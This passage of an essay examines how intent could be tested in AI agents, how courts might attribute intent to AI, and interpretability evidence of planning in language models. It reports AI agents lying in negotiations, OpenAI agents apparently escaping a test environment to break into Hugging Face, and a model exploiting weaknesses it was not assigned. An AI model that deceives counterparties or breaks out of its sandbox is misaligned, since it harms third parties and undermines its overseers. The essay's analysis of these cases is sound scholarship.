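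The reference to circumstances corrects a fault that Ward and colleagues find in the earlier account. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first define intending to influence something, such as how long a person watches videos, and then define intending a particular result, which must be the best possible one for the agent. A recommendation program that is meant to keep people watching might sometimes get its best score when a user falls asleep with the app open, even though it can't make anyone fall asleep. On Ward and colleagues' reading, the earlier definition implies that this program intends people to watch only when they are asleep. Under the new definition, an agent can't intentionally cause something that it believes it can't affect.

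The agent's beliefs matter in another way too. Ward and colleagues retell an old philosophical example about Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't kill him intentionally. A tester who knew only what Louis wanted and what happened would wrongly conclude that he did.

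### Tests on a game player and a language model

Testers rarely know what a machine believes or values, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version of the test. The tester guarantees an outcome and observes whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the agent intended that outcome, again subject to the rule about the smallest set. Ward and colleagues prove that this version gives the same answers as the original definition if the agent would choose the best policy whenever the tester guarantees an outcome, and would switch policies only for a strictly better result.

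They apply the test to experiments by Langosco and colleagues on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right to collect a coin. Langosco's team trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the program still ran to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin did not change the program's behaviour, so getting the coin was not, by itself, why it ran to the right. A program trained with coins in many different places changed course. On the original training levels, the two programs would have seemed equally intent on getting the coin.

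Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, and GPT-4's answer was to call the emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the answer changed to recommending aspirin. Under the test, this change means that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

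In another demonstration, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit, stopped once the user had mentioned a banana, and kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead. They then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". The model first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and moved on once the user had said it, so "monkey" counts as an intended means under the test.

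The test worked poorly in another case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest other explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or naming it may have made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make the explosive.

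The same could be true of the ambulance. A tester can place a coin in front of a game character, but can only tell a language model that help is coming, and that sentence may affect the answer in other ways. The apple is a useful check because it adds a similar sentence without achieving the goal. An answer may also change by chance, and these demonstrations used only a few conversations each. A convincing test would compare how often the answer changes over many runs, with the guarantee and with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Later models may also behave differently from GPT-4.

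The behavioural test is also easy to pass. A thermostat leaves the heating off if someone guarantees that the room will be at 20 degrees, so by this test it intends to warm the room when it turns the heating on. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, but reply that the better a system fits the model of a rational agent, the more appropriate it is to ascribe intentions to it. This reintroduces degrees, though they don't give a scale.

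Passing the test also doesn't show commitment in Bratman's sense. An agent that reconsiders everything at each step will drop the detour once it is sure of getting the photograph, as a committed agent would. A drone that fixes its route at take-off and never checks it again might fail if the guarantee came mid-flight, even if it had a good reason for choosing the route. A tester should therefore introduce the guarantee before the agent makes its plan.

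### Side effects that the agent foresaw

Suppose a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it. If the passengers were going to die anyway, he would still have to destroy the plane to get the money. The test therefore classes their deaths as a side effect, and few people would be satisfied with that classification.

In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) seeks definitions that apply to any kind of AI, whatever its internal workings. Ward and colleagues list seven requirements from Ashton's work and argue that their own definition meets most of them. For example, an intended result need not be likely, and an agent can intend something and fail, as when a drone sets out to photograph the depot but finds it covered in fog. Ashton also requires that foreseen side effects can count as *indirectly* intended, but Ward and colleagues deliberately exclude them.

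Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, adds the missing category, which criminal law calls oblique intent, to existing counterfactual definitions, including Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. An investigator doesn't need to know the agent's utility function to identify oblique intent, since a side effect can qualify without the agent wanting it. For the drone over the village, the investigator would need to establish what effect the drone expected the noise to have, but not how much it valued the photograph.

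### Power over a harm and closeness to maximising it

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, start from an event that has already happened, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. They model the situation as a Markov decision process, a list of possible states of the world, the actions available in each and the probabilities of what happens next. For each state $s$, a computer finds the highest and lowest probability of a collision that any reasonable way of driving would produce, $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$. It also finds the probability under the car's actual policy, $P_\pi$. Two quantities follow:

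$$\sigma(s) = P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s) \qquad\qquad \rho(s) = \frac{P_\pi(s) - P_{\min}(s)}{P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s)}$$

The scope of agency, $\sigma$, is how much the car could change the probability of the collision. The intention quotient, $\rho$, is how close the car came to making the collision as likely as it could. If the car could have made the probability anything from 0.1 to 0.9 and its driving made it 0.7, the scope is 0.8 and the quotient is 0.75. Over a whole journey, the method averages the quotients and gives more weight to moments when the scope was larger.

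In the test case, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a crossing where the road is slippery and a parked truck blocks the view. The model has about 120,000 states. The comparison excludes cars that stop when nobody is near, because almost any driver would seem to intend the collision when compared with a car that never moves. Cano Córdoba and colleagues count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, but only if the scope is at least 0.5.

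The car's quotient was 0.73, close to the upper threshold, but its scope was only 0.18, meaning that even a careful car might have hit the pedestrian on that road. Because this result was inconclusive, the method generated variations on the scene, changing how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. On a drier road, for instance, braking makes more difference, so failing to brake is better evidence of intention. The researchers then compared three cars with different driving policies.

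| Car | Scenes analysed | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Second | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The variations were useful because the original scene was not enough to tell the cars apart with confidence. It is less clear that the quotient measures intention. If the drone's detour has a 0.9 probability of waking the village and a 0.9 probability of producing a photograph, and the straight route never does either, then both outcomes have a scope of 0.9 and a quotient of 1. By this method, the evidence that the drone intended each outcome is equally strong, although one was its reason for going and the other was a side effect.

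A car designed only to arrive quickly could get a high quotient in the same way, because driving fast through a crossing comes close to maximising the chance of hitting someone. Most people would call that car reckless. Moving the pedestrian to the other side of the road would help distinguish recklessness from intent, because the goal of arriving quickly wouldn't explain why the car swerved to follow them.

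Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because their method has no access to what the car believed. The quotient measures evidence, so a value of 0.53 doesn't mean that the second car half intended to hit someone. They suggest that the quotient could also be read as a measure of commitment to reaching a state, but they don't model how an agent reconsiders its aims over time, which is where Bratman would look for commitment. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), presents the method as a way to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused unintended harm.

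### Many agents at once

Zhang, Zeng and Chen (2022), in *Intention Recognition for Multiple Agents*, try to identify which members of a group share an intention. Their method uses landmarks, which are states that suggest where an agent is heading, such as a junction that leads to only one exit. It compares each agent's actions so far with those that typically lead to each landmark, and converts the similarities into probabilities. It then groups agents with similar probabilities.

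They tested this in Tileworld, a simulated grid where agents earn points by carrying tiles to holes and some tiles need two carriers. Agents that used the method to find partners scored more than agents that worked alone. In a simulation of a university building, where people chose between the lift and the stairs, a refined version of the method was about as accurate as one using Bayesian networks and took less computing time. Accuracy fell when the researchers set the number of groups too low.

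The method requires seeing every state and action, and someone who knows the setting has to choose the landmarks. It groups agents that are doing similar things, so it could help the guard spot several drones converging on the same transformer. But people who share a plan often divide up the work. If twelve drones each photograph a different stretch of fence, the method would probably put them in different groups, unless someone had marked the whole substation as one landmark.

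### What the observer has to know

The methods also differ in how much an observer has to know before starting.

| Method | What the observer needs | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Five measures (Pandžić and colleagues) | A long record of actions and events, and a boundary between the agent and its surroundings | How far the agent's actions look intentional, whatever their goal |
| Guaranteed outcomes, original version (Ward and colleagues, after Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) | The agent's beliefs, its utilities and its alternatives | Whether a particular outcome was a reason for the action |
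| Guaranteed outcomes, behavioural version (Ward and colleagues) | The chance to rerun the agent with outcomes fixed, and grounds for thinking it adapts sensibly | The same, if those grounds are good |
| Scope and quotient (Cano Córdoba and colleagues) | An accurate model of the surroundings, and what the agent would do in each relevant state | How much power it had over an event, and how close it came to making the event as likely as possible |
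| Landmarks (Zhang and colleagues) | A full view of states and actions, a list of landmarks and the usual ways of reaching them | Which agents seem to be heading for the same thing |

The guard can't meet any of these conditions in a minute, but the drone's manufacturer could meet several after the flight. It has the software and probably a simulator, so it can replay the approach to the substation with photographs of the site already in the drone's memory. If the drone now flies straight to its customer, it had left its route to get the pictures. If it still leaves its route, the engineers can move the crane, change the wind or switch to the old route planner, and see which change keeps it on course.

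Generative agents are harder to replay because the websites and people they dealt with will have changed. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also need the agent's policy as a list of what it does in each state, and they say that someone would first have to extract such a list from a neural network. A language model can receive almost any text, so a complete list is impossible. An investigator would have to sample the agent's behaviour in a limited set of situations, and the verdict would depend on which ones they chose.

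## The view that the law can assign intent without finding a mind in the machine

Criminal courts routinely decide what a defendant intended without knowing the defendant's utilities or being able to test what the defendant would have done if one outcome had been guaranteed. Some lawyers think judges could do the same for machines, because intent in law is mainly a way of deciding who is responsible for what. On this view, a court can treat an agent's conduct as intentional without deciding whether the agent has mental states. The idea works fairly well for contracts and compensation, but much less well for crimes.

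### How courts find intent in people and companies

Mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", is the mental element of a crime. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, the legal philosopher Duff gives the example of a man who puts sugar in his aunt's tea. The act is ordinarily innocent, but it is attempted murder if he believes the sugar is poison and means to kill her.

The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, grades the mental element of a crime. Suppose a drone hits a transformer and cuts off a town's electricity.

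| Grade | What the operator had in mind |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanted to cut off the electricity |
| Knowledge | Wanted something else, such as a close photograph, but was practically certain that the drone would cut off the electricity |
| Recklessness | Knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and flew anyway |
| Negligence | Didn't think of the risk, but a reasonable person would have |

The man who bombs a plane for the insurance money acts with the purpose of destroying the plane and with the knowledge that the passengers will die. Most American federal offences use other terms, such as "knowingly" and "willfully". A guide by Just Security explains that a person acts knowingly if aware of the facts that make the conduct criminal, even without knowing that it is unlawful. To act willfully, the person must also mean to do something the law forbids.

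Judges infer all this from what the accused did and said and from the circumstances, which is roughly the evidence the guard uses. They have also often presumed that people intend the natural and probable consequences of their acts. Many describe their task as inferring a private mental state from its outward signs. Duff thinks this is badly mistaken. A doctor who infers measles from a rash could check for the virus, but if these judges were right, nobody could ever check an inference about someone else's mind. Each person could observe intentions causing behaviour only in their own mind, and one case is a poor basis for conclusions about everybody else. A confession wouldn't help, because we would already have to assume that the speaker meant something by the sounds to hear them as a confession.

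If Duff is right, courts can't have been proving intent by finding a hidden inner event. Though this doesn't show that machines have intentions, it weakens one reason for refusing to consider the question in court, namely that nobody could find such an event in a machine.

Companies are a more familiar problem, since a company has no mind apart from those of the people who work for it. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) describes how American courts convict companies anyway, either by imputing an employee's state of mind to the company or by adding together what several employees knew. Judges also stretch the mental element for individuals. Under the rule of wilful blindness, someone who deliberately avoids finding out a fact may count as knowing it.

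Contract law relies even less on private states of mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious.

### Five factors

Gervais and Nay conclude that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, and propose applying it to AI systems. They separate three questions that people tend to confuse. Status concerns whether an agent can own property or bring a lawsuit. Attribution concerns whether an agent's false statement counts as its owner's deliberate lie. Governance concerns who must carry insurance or keep logs. A judge can decide whether the owner lied without giving the agent any legal status.

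This approach also avoids the dispute about derived intentions. A company's intent comes entirely from people, yet courts still attribute it to the company. Gervais and Nay care whether an agent's behaviour is structured, predictable and likely enough to make people rely on it.

They list five factors for a court to weigh. Suppose a company tells a generative agent to buy 40 laptops at the best price. The agent writes to a supplier, falsely stating that a rival has offered them at £600 each, and the supplier cuts its price to match.

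| Factor | Why it matters | The laptop agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | Shows how far the conduct went beyond the instructions | High: nobody told it to invent a rival |
| Goal persistence | Distinguishes purposeful conduct from accident | High if it tries another story when the supplier refuses |
| Induced reliance | The owner invited people to trust the system | High if it writes as the company's purchasing department |
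| Opacity | Proving a particular person's intent may be impossible | High if the company can't reconstruct why it wrote this |
| Deployment context | Dangerous settings and vulnerable people justify a lower threshold | Low: two businesses are haggling |

A court could reasonably treat the lie as the company's own when deciding whether the supplier should get its money back. Gervais and Nay point out that employers already answer for misrepresentations their human agents make within the scope of their authority. The same factors wouldn't make the purchasing manager guilty of criminal fraud if the manager knew nothing about the lie. Gervais and Nay regard this difference as an advantage of the method.

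They also ran two experiments to see whether agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of purpose. In one, an agent had to build a small web service with a login system while files went missing, permissions failed and settings became corrupted. In 50 trials the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it almost never simply repeated a failed command. The trials with the most obstacles had the highest completion rate, apparently because small repairs were hopeless and the agent started again with a different design.

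In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They reached agreement every time and wrote terms that nobody had suggested. They also made up budget ceilings and cost constraints, although their instructions mentioned no such tactics.

A company should therefore expect lies like the laptop agent's. The evidence about what agents intend is weaker. The web-service trials gave the agent one goal and apparently no good reason to drop it, so a committed agent might get the same score as one that can't change course. An AI coding tool, Claude Code, also built and ran the experiments and made the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. Gervais and Nay see this as further evidence of such systems' independence, but it is also a good reason for someone else to repeat the work.

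Of the five factors, autonomy and persistence are evidence about what the agent was doing, but opacity isn't, since a broken navigation system can be just as hard to explain as a deceptive one. An agent also doesn't become more purposeful because its user is a child. These last two factors are reasons to hold somebody liable. Gervais and Nay say that their factors don't establish intent in any deeper sense, so a ruling that an agent acted "intentionally" under this test would be poor evidence in the philosophical debate. They also don't weight the factors, so a company could find it hard to predict how a court would rule when the factors conflict.

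### Risky agents and dangerous dogs

A court could also ignore the machine's intentions and judge the people who built or used the machine. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the premise that current AI programs lack intentions in the human sense. If liability depended on intention, people could escape it by using a program. Ayres and Balkin would therefore hold the people behind AI to objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would have done. Where a rule requires an intention, they would have courts presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Their general principle is that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one.

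One well-known way of judging reasonableness comes from the American judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent for leaving out a precaution if its cost, $B$, is less than the probability of the harm, $P$, times the size of the loss, $L$:

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose software that keeps parcel drones away from substations costs £20,000 a year and prevents a £5 million blackout that would otherwise have a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year. The expected loss without the software is £50,000 a year, which is more than the software costs. We can therefore judge that leaving it out is negligent without knowing what the drone was trying to do.

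Ayres and Balkin apply their approach to defamation. Suppose someone asks a language model for a list of a politician's crimes and the model invents several. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must show "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a model has no intentions, it can't have malice, so the politician would have no case against its developer. Ayres and Balkin would treat the model like a defectively designed product. The court would examine how the developer chose the training data, tested the model and filtered its answers. A person who wrote a prompt to produce defamatory material and then published the result would count as having actual malice.

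They make a similar proposal for copyright, where a "willful" infringement can cost up to $150,000 per work. The proposal would let AI companies claim fair use only if they had taken reasonable steps to prevent copying, such as filtering out answers that reproduce long stretches of the training material.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the best justifications for requiring proof of a guilty state of mind, despite the convenience of objective standards, concern human liberty. People who fear punishment for honest mistakes will keep quiet, and the US Supreme Court relied on this concern in *Counterman v. Colorado* when it required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats had understood their effect. These justifications don't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and doesn't fall silent out of fear.

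The company that runs the program may well be afraid of liability, though, and could have its model refuse every question about a politician's record. Ayres and Balkin consider the interests of the people who want answers, but reply that American courts generally apply the same standard whether they are protecting speakers or listeners. That reply doesn't address the risk that the company will refuse too much. A better answer is that a negligence standard requires only reasonable precautions, so a company that takes them isn't liable even if its model sometimes gets things wrong.

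Ayres and Balkin's proposal is closer to Gervais and Nay's than Gervais and Nay suggest. Both proposals hold people liable and allow courts to ascribe intentions to software, although Gervais and Nay present Ayres and Balkin as denying that machine behaviour bears on intent. The proposals would probably lead to different results if the laptop company had tested its agent carefully and it lied anyway. Gervais and Nay would still be inclined to treat the lie as the company's, as they would an employee's lie. Ayres and Balkin's reasonableness test might clear the company, although they too compare AI users to employers, who are liable for their employees' wrongs even if the employers were careful.

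Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have drawn on medieval English law on dogs. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes their "canine agentic framework", which sorts systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them.

| | Someone answers for it | Nobody clearly answers for it |
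|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: software that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents outside anyone's control |

In this analogy between AI agents and animals, owners pay for the harm done by Pomeranians and pit bulls, and regulators watch the pit bulls more closely. Foxes are largely tolerable, but the researchers want regulation to keep wolves away from anything dangerous. Weinstock suggests digital "dog tags" that record an agent's owner, permissions and capabilities.

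Animal law supports this idea. Gervais and Nay note that American courts impose strict liability, meaning liability even without fault, on keepers of wild animals and on owners who know their animal is dangerous. The animal's intention does not matter in either case. Gervais and Nay add that people design AI systems, whereas nobody engineers an animal's objectives, which is a further reason to hold the makers responsible.

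The categories are less clear in practice. *Harvard Magazine* treats the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI owned them and was running them at the time. They were therefore escaped pit bulls under the framework's own two tests, and whether someone is held responsible for them depends on what courts decide about the owner.

### When programs make the contract

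The leading case on whose knowledge counts when software makes a deal is *Quoine v B2C2* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded on it with software written by a Mr Boonen, which offered the currency ether at 10 bitcoin each, an extremely high price, whenever the exchange had too few orders to calculate a normal price. On 19 April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems caused such a shortage of orders. The exchange automatically closed out some other customers' positions and bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. Quoine then reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

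A contract may be void if one side knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term. Neither side in this case knew that the trades were happening, so the trial judge looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the relevant part of the software. The Court of Appeal agreed but also considered what he knew up to the moment of the contract, because otherwise someone could discover a mistake while the program was running, leave it on and keep the profit.

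The programmer doesn't have to foresee the exact mistake. The court asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the software, knew or ought to have known that only a mistaken person would ever accept those prices, and whether he meant to exploit this. It accepted the trial judge's finding that he had included the prices mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. Four judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

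Lord Mance dissented, reasoning that any human trader who saw those prices would have known at once that something had gone wrong. B2C2 realised this itself when it looked at the records the next morning, and it sent Quoine a message headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". He would have let the court undo the trades on the basis of what B2C2 would have thought if it had been watching. The majority found this artificial, since both sides had chosen to trade without anyone watching.

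The majority's approach depends on a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, so a judge can work backwards from the output to the programmer's reason for it. This fails for the laptop agent, because no engineer wrote code telling it to invent rival offers. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* takes up this problem, and the trial judge had already said that the law would need to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The extended period may still help if the purchasing manager reads the agent's messages, notices the invented offers and leaves it running, because the court can then examine a human state of mind. If nobody reads the messages, Lord Mance's question is easier to answer than the majority's, because most buyers would recognise a lie about a rival offer if they saw it.

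American law already accepts that software can make contracts that no person reviews. Gervais and Nay cite the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and the federal E-SIGN Act, under which the decision to use the system supplies the necessary intent. They also discuss *Anderson v. TikTok*, in which a federal appeals court treated an algorithm's selection of videos as the platform's own expressive conduct and gave the algorithm no legal standing.

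The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applies to civil lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system. Defendants who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

*Civil Code section 1714.46*, which the bill created, still allows other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. The laptop company couldn't defend itself in a Californian court just by saying that the agent acted alone, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the lie. The supplier's lawyers would then want evidence like the negotiation experiment.

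### Breaking in when nobody meant to

Civil courts can make a company pay without finding that anyone meant any harm, but hacking offences usually require proof of intent. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and no human appears to have told them to. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that a human who knowingly did the same would have committed a crime, but that an agent may simply be pursuing its assigned goal by methods outside its authorised scope. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, thinks Congress may need to act because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in.

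The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI, and compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that escaped. But Robert Morris released a program he had written to spread to other people's computers, so he intended the access even if he didn't intend the damage, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents inside the test.

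Prosecutors might try several ways round this, but none works easily. One is to rely on recklessness. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest in *AI Gone Rogue* that a CFAA provision with a recklessness standard could apply to a company that deliberately disables safety guardrails while leaving a network connection open. But in that provision the recklessness concerns the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

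Prosecutors could also invoke the doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who shoots at one person and hits another counts as having intended to hit the victim. OpenAI did want its agents to break into the practice targets, but it had permission to attack those, and transferring an innocent intention to a new victim doesn't make that intention guilty.

Adding up what employees knew comes closer to establishing intent. If one employee knew that the guardrails were down, another knew about the network link, and a third knew that agents tend to stray from their targets, then the company as a whole knew of a serious risk. According to a blog post by seldo, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, researchers, including some from OpenAI, had published results in May from the same hacking test. One model captured 210 targets, but 90 of these didn't count because it had got in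 through a weakness other than the assigned one. This was some warning, though using the wrong weakness in a practice target falls well short of attacking a real company. Even if the warning was clear enough to make the company reckless about a break-in, that wouldn't mean the company intended one.

The remaining possibility is to say that the agents intended the access and impute their intent to OpenAI, just as courts impute an employee's intent to an employer. This seems to follow from the view that intent is only a legal tool, but Gervais and Nay do not go that far. They argue that a criminal conviction expresses moral blame, and that stretching mens rea too far would damage the credibility of criminal law. I think they are right to stop there, but this makes their functional account of intent much less useful in criminal cases than in civil ones.

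They would look instead at the decision to use the system. Legislators could create an endangerment offence, which punishes people for knowingly exposing others to a substantial and unjustifiable risk, whether or not harm follows. In Britain, the law firm Mishcon de Reya raises a similar possibility in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, where it sees a potential gap in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 and asks when negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do real cyber harm should be an offence. Such an offence would at least describe what the people did. Its drafters would have to avoid punishing responsible security testing, which sometimes involves running dangerous systems on purpose.

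Criminal charges look unlikely for now. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026) reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested limiting investigations to people who create models intending to commit a crime. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that two senators have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators", but this comes from a small news site and needs confirming.

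Civil claims are moving faster. The CFAA lets victims sue for some losses. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports a lawsuit against OpenAI over its agents' attacks. An ordinary negligence claim would not require proof of intent. A security executive told the *Los Angeles Times* that someone who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does, even if they didn't intend it.

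### Holding the system itself liable

If the agents meant to break in and no human did, one option is to hold the agents responsible. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy has proposed direct criminal liability for AI systems. Gervais and Nay reply that nobody can punish, deter or shame such a system, and that its developer or user would end up paying any fine.

People often fear that a machine with legal personhood would take blame that belongs to people. In Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, a bioethicist calls this "responsibility laundering". Stuart and Kneer also worry that people who blame an AI system may blame its owners and designers less. Instead of granting personhood, the bioethicist would require every agent to have a "human-of-record", a named person who sets the limits of what it may do, can always switch it off, and remains answerable even if it exceeds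 those limits. Some American states are writing laws against AI personhood.

Defenders of personhood can point out that companies are also legal persons, which usually makes them easier to sue. Shruti Rajagopalan has a good answer in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). For two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders, whom courts can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without such an officeholder, and declaring it a legal person wouldn't supply one. She concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient.

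Thomas Buocz and Iris Eisenberger, whose work Gervais and Nay discuss, take a more modest view of personhood, treating it as just a bundle of legal rules. Legislators could then give an agent a duty to pay compensation without giving it a right to vote or to free speech. This makes the idea less alarming, but the agent would still need money to pay with. Gervais and Nay observe that in several American states an AI system can already run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Suppose someone puts a trading agent in such a company with £10,000 in the bank, and it causes £2 million of damage. If the company is the only defendant, the victims recover 0.5% of their losses.

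The case for holding the system liable is strongest for untraceable agents, the wolves, which may have no owner to sue. Weinstock suggests treating them somewhat like corporations, backed by industry-funded insurance pools or government compensation funds. These pools or funds could pay victims whether or not the agent is considered a person. Personhood might still be useful for freezing an agent's accounts or seizing its earnings. If the agent has a known owner, personhood would add little that the victims need and would give the owner someone else to blame.

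## Whether anything in a language model does the work of an intention

A court can make the laptop company pay for its agent's lie without knowing whether anything inside the agent resembled an intention to deceive. Philosophers who disagree about whether the agent had such an intention do have to consider that question, and part of their disagreement is factual. Researchers can record the numbers inside a language model while it runs, change some of them and see how the output changes. They can therefore look for an internal state that does for the model what an intention does for a person.

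### Five features to look for

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, has proposed what a state in a language model would have to be like to function as an intention. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, he describes five features that philosophers associate with intentions and says he relies heavily on Bratman for commitment and planning.

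| Feature | Example in a person |
|---|---|
| Directive function | A belief that there is beer in the fridge should fit the facts, but an intention to put beer there should change them |
| Distality | People intend to click their fingers now and to retire in thirty years |
| Abstraction | A dancer intends an exact movement, while a job-seeker may just intend to find something well paid |
| Commitment | Someone who wants cake and wants to lose weight settles on one, and doesn't reopen the question without a reason |
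| Planning | Intending to go on holiday next summer leads to buying tickets and rules out plans that clash |

Williams doesn't offer this as a strict definition. A state might have some of the features and lack others, and he thinks describing which ones it has could be more informative than a yes-or-no answer.

He applies the list to two kinds of state that other researchers have found. One is the function vector. If a prompt consists of "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a language model will usually continue with "down". Eric Todd and colleagues found an internal state that a model forms when it processes such pairs of opposites. When they inserted this state while the model was processing the single word "common", the model produced "rare". They found similar states for translating English into Spanish and for matching countries to capitals. A function vector directs what the model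 does, and it is fairly abstract, since "give the opposite" applies to any word that has an opposite. But the team didn't study how these states affect one another, so their results provide little evidence about planning.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

The better evidence of planning comes from a poem. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line has to rhyme and make sense. Anthropic reports that the researchers had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought.

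The researchers used a method that breaks the model's internal state into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line, and they influenced the words leading up to "rabbit" as well as the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed these features at the line break and injected features for a different word, the line ended differently. The same intervention at other positions had no effect.

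The intervention matters more than finding the features. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the model uses the information. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a simple program trained to read some fact off the model's internal state. A probe can succeed even if the model never uses that information. It can also pick up the wrong thing. Millière and Buckner cite probes that seemed to detect whether a statement was true but did worse than chance on the negations of those statements.

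In their 2026 paper *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested whether language models hold information about a coming rhyme and whether they use it. They studied three families of models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. Their probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. They then used activation patching, which copies part of the internal state from one run into another to see whether the output changes to match. Only Gemma-3-27B, which has about 27 billion weights, relied on the rhyme information at the line break. Using probes alone, researchers might have concluded that all three families plan their rhymes.

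*What's the plan?* (2026) has more positive results. It reports that steering, which pushes a model's internal state in a chosen direction, can change the rhyme or the answer to a question in many models. These findings may not conflict, because steering shows that a push can change the output, whereas patching is a better guide to whether the model normally depends on information stored at that point.

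*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning a word only if the same internal state helps cause both that word and earlier text that prepares for it. Some models do this in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" makes the model write "an" instead of "a", and removing the feature changes the output. In rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones rarely planned far ahead.

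Most of this is close to clicking one's fingers on Williams's scale of distality. There is also evidence of look-ahead outside poetry. Millière and Buckner cite a network trained on chess that learned to look several moves ahead.

### Predicting a rhyme and settling on one

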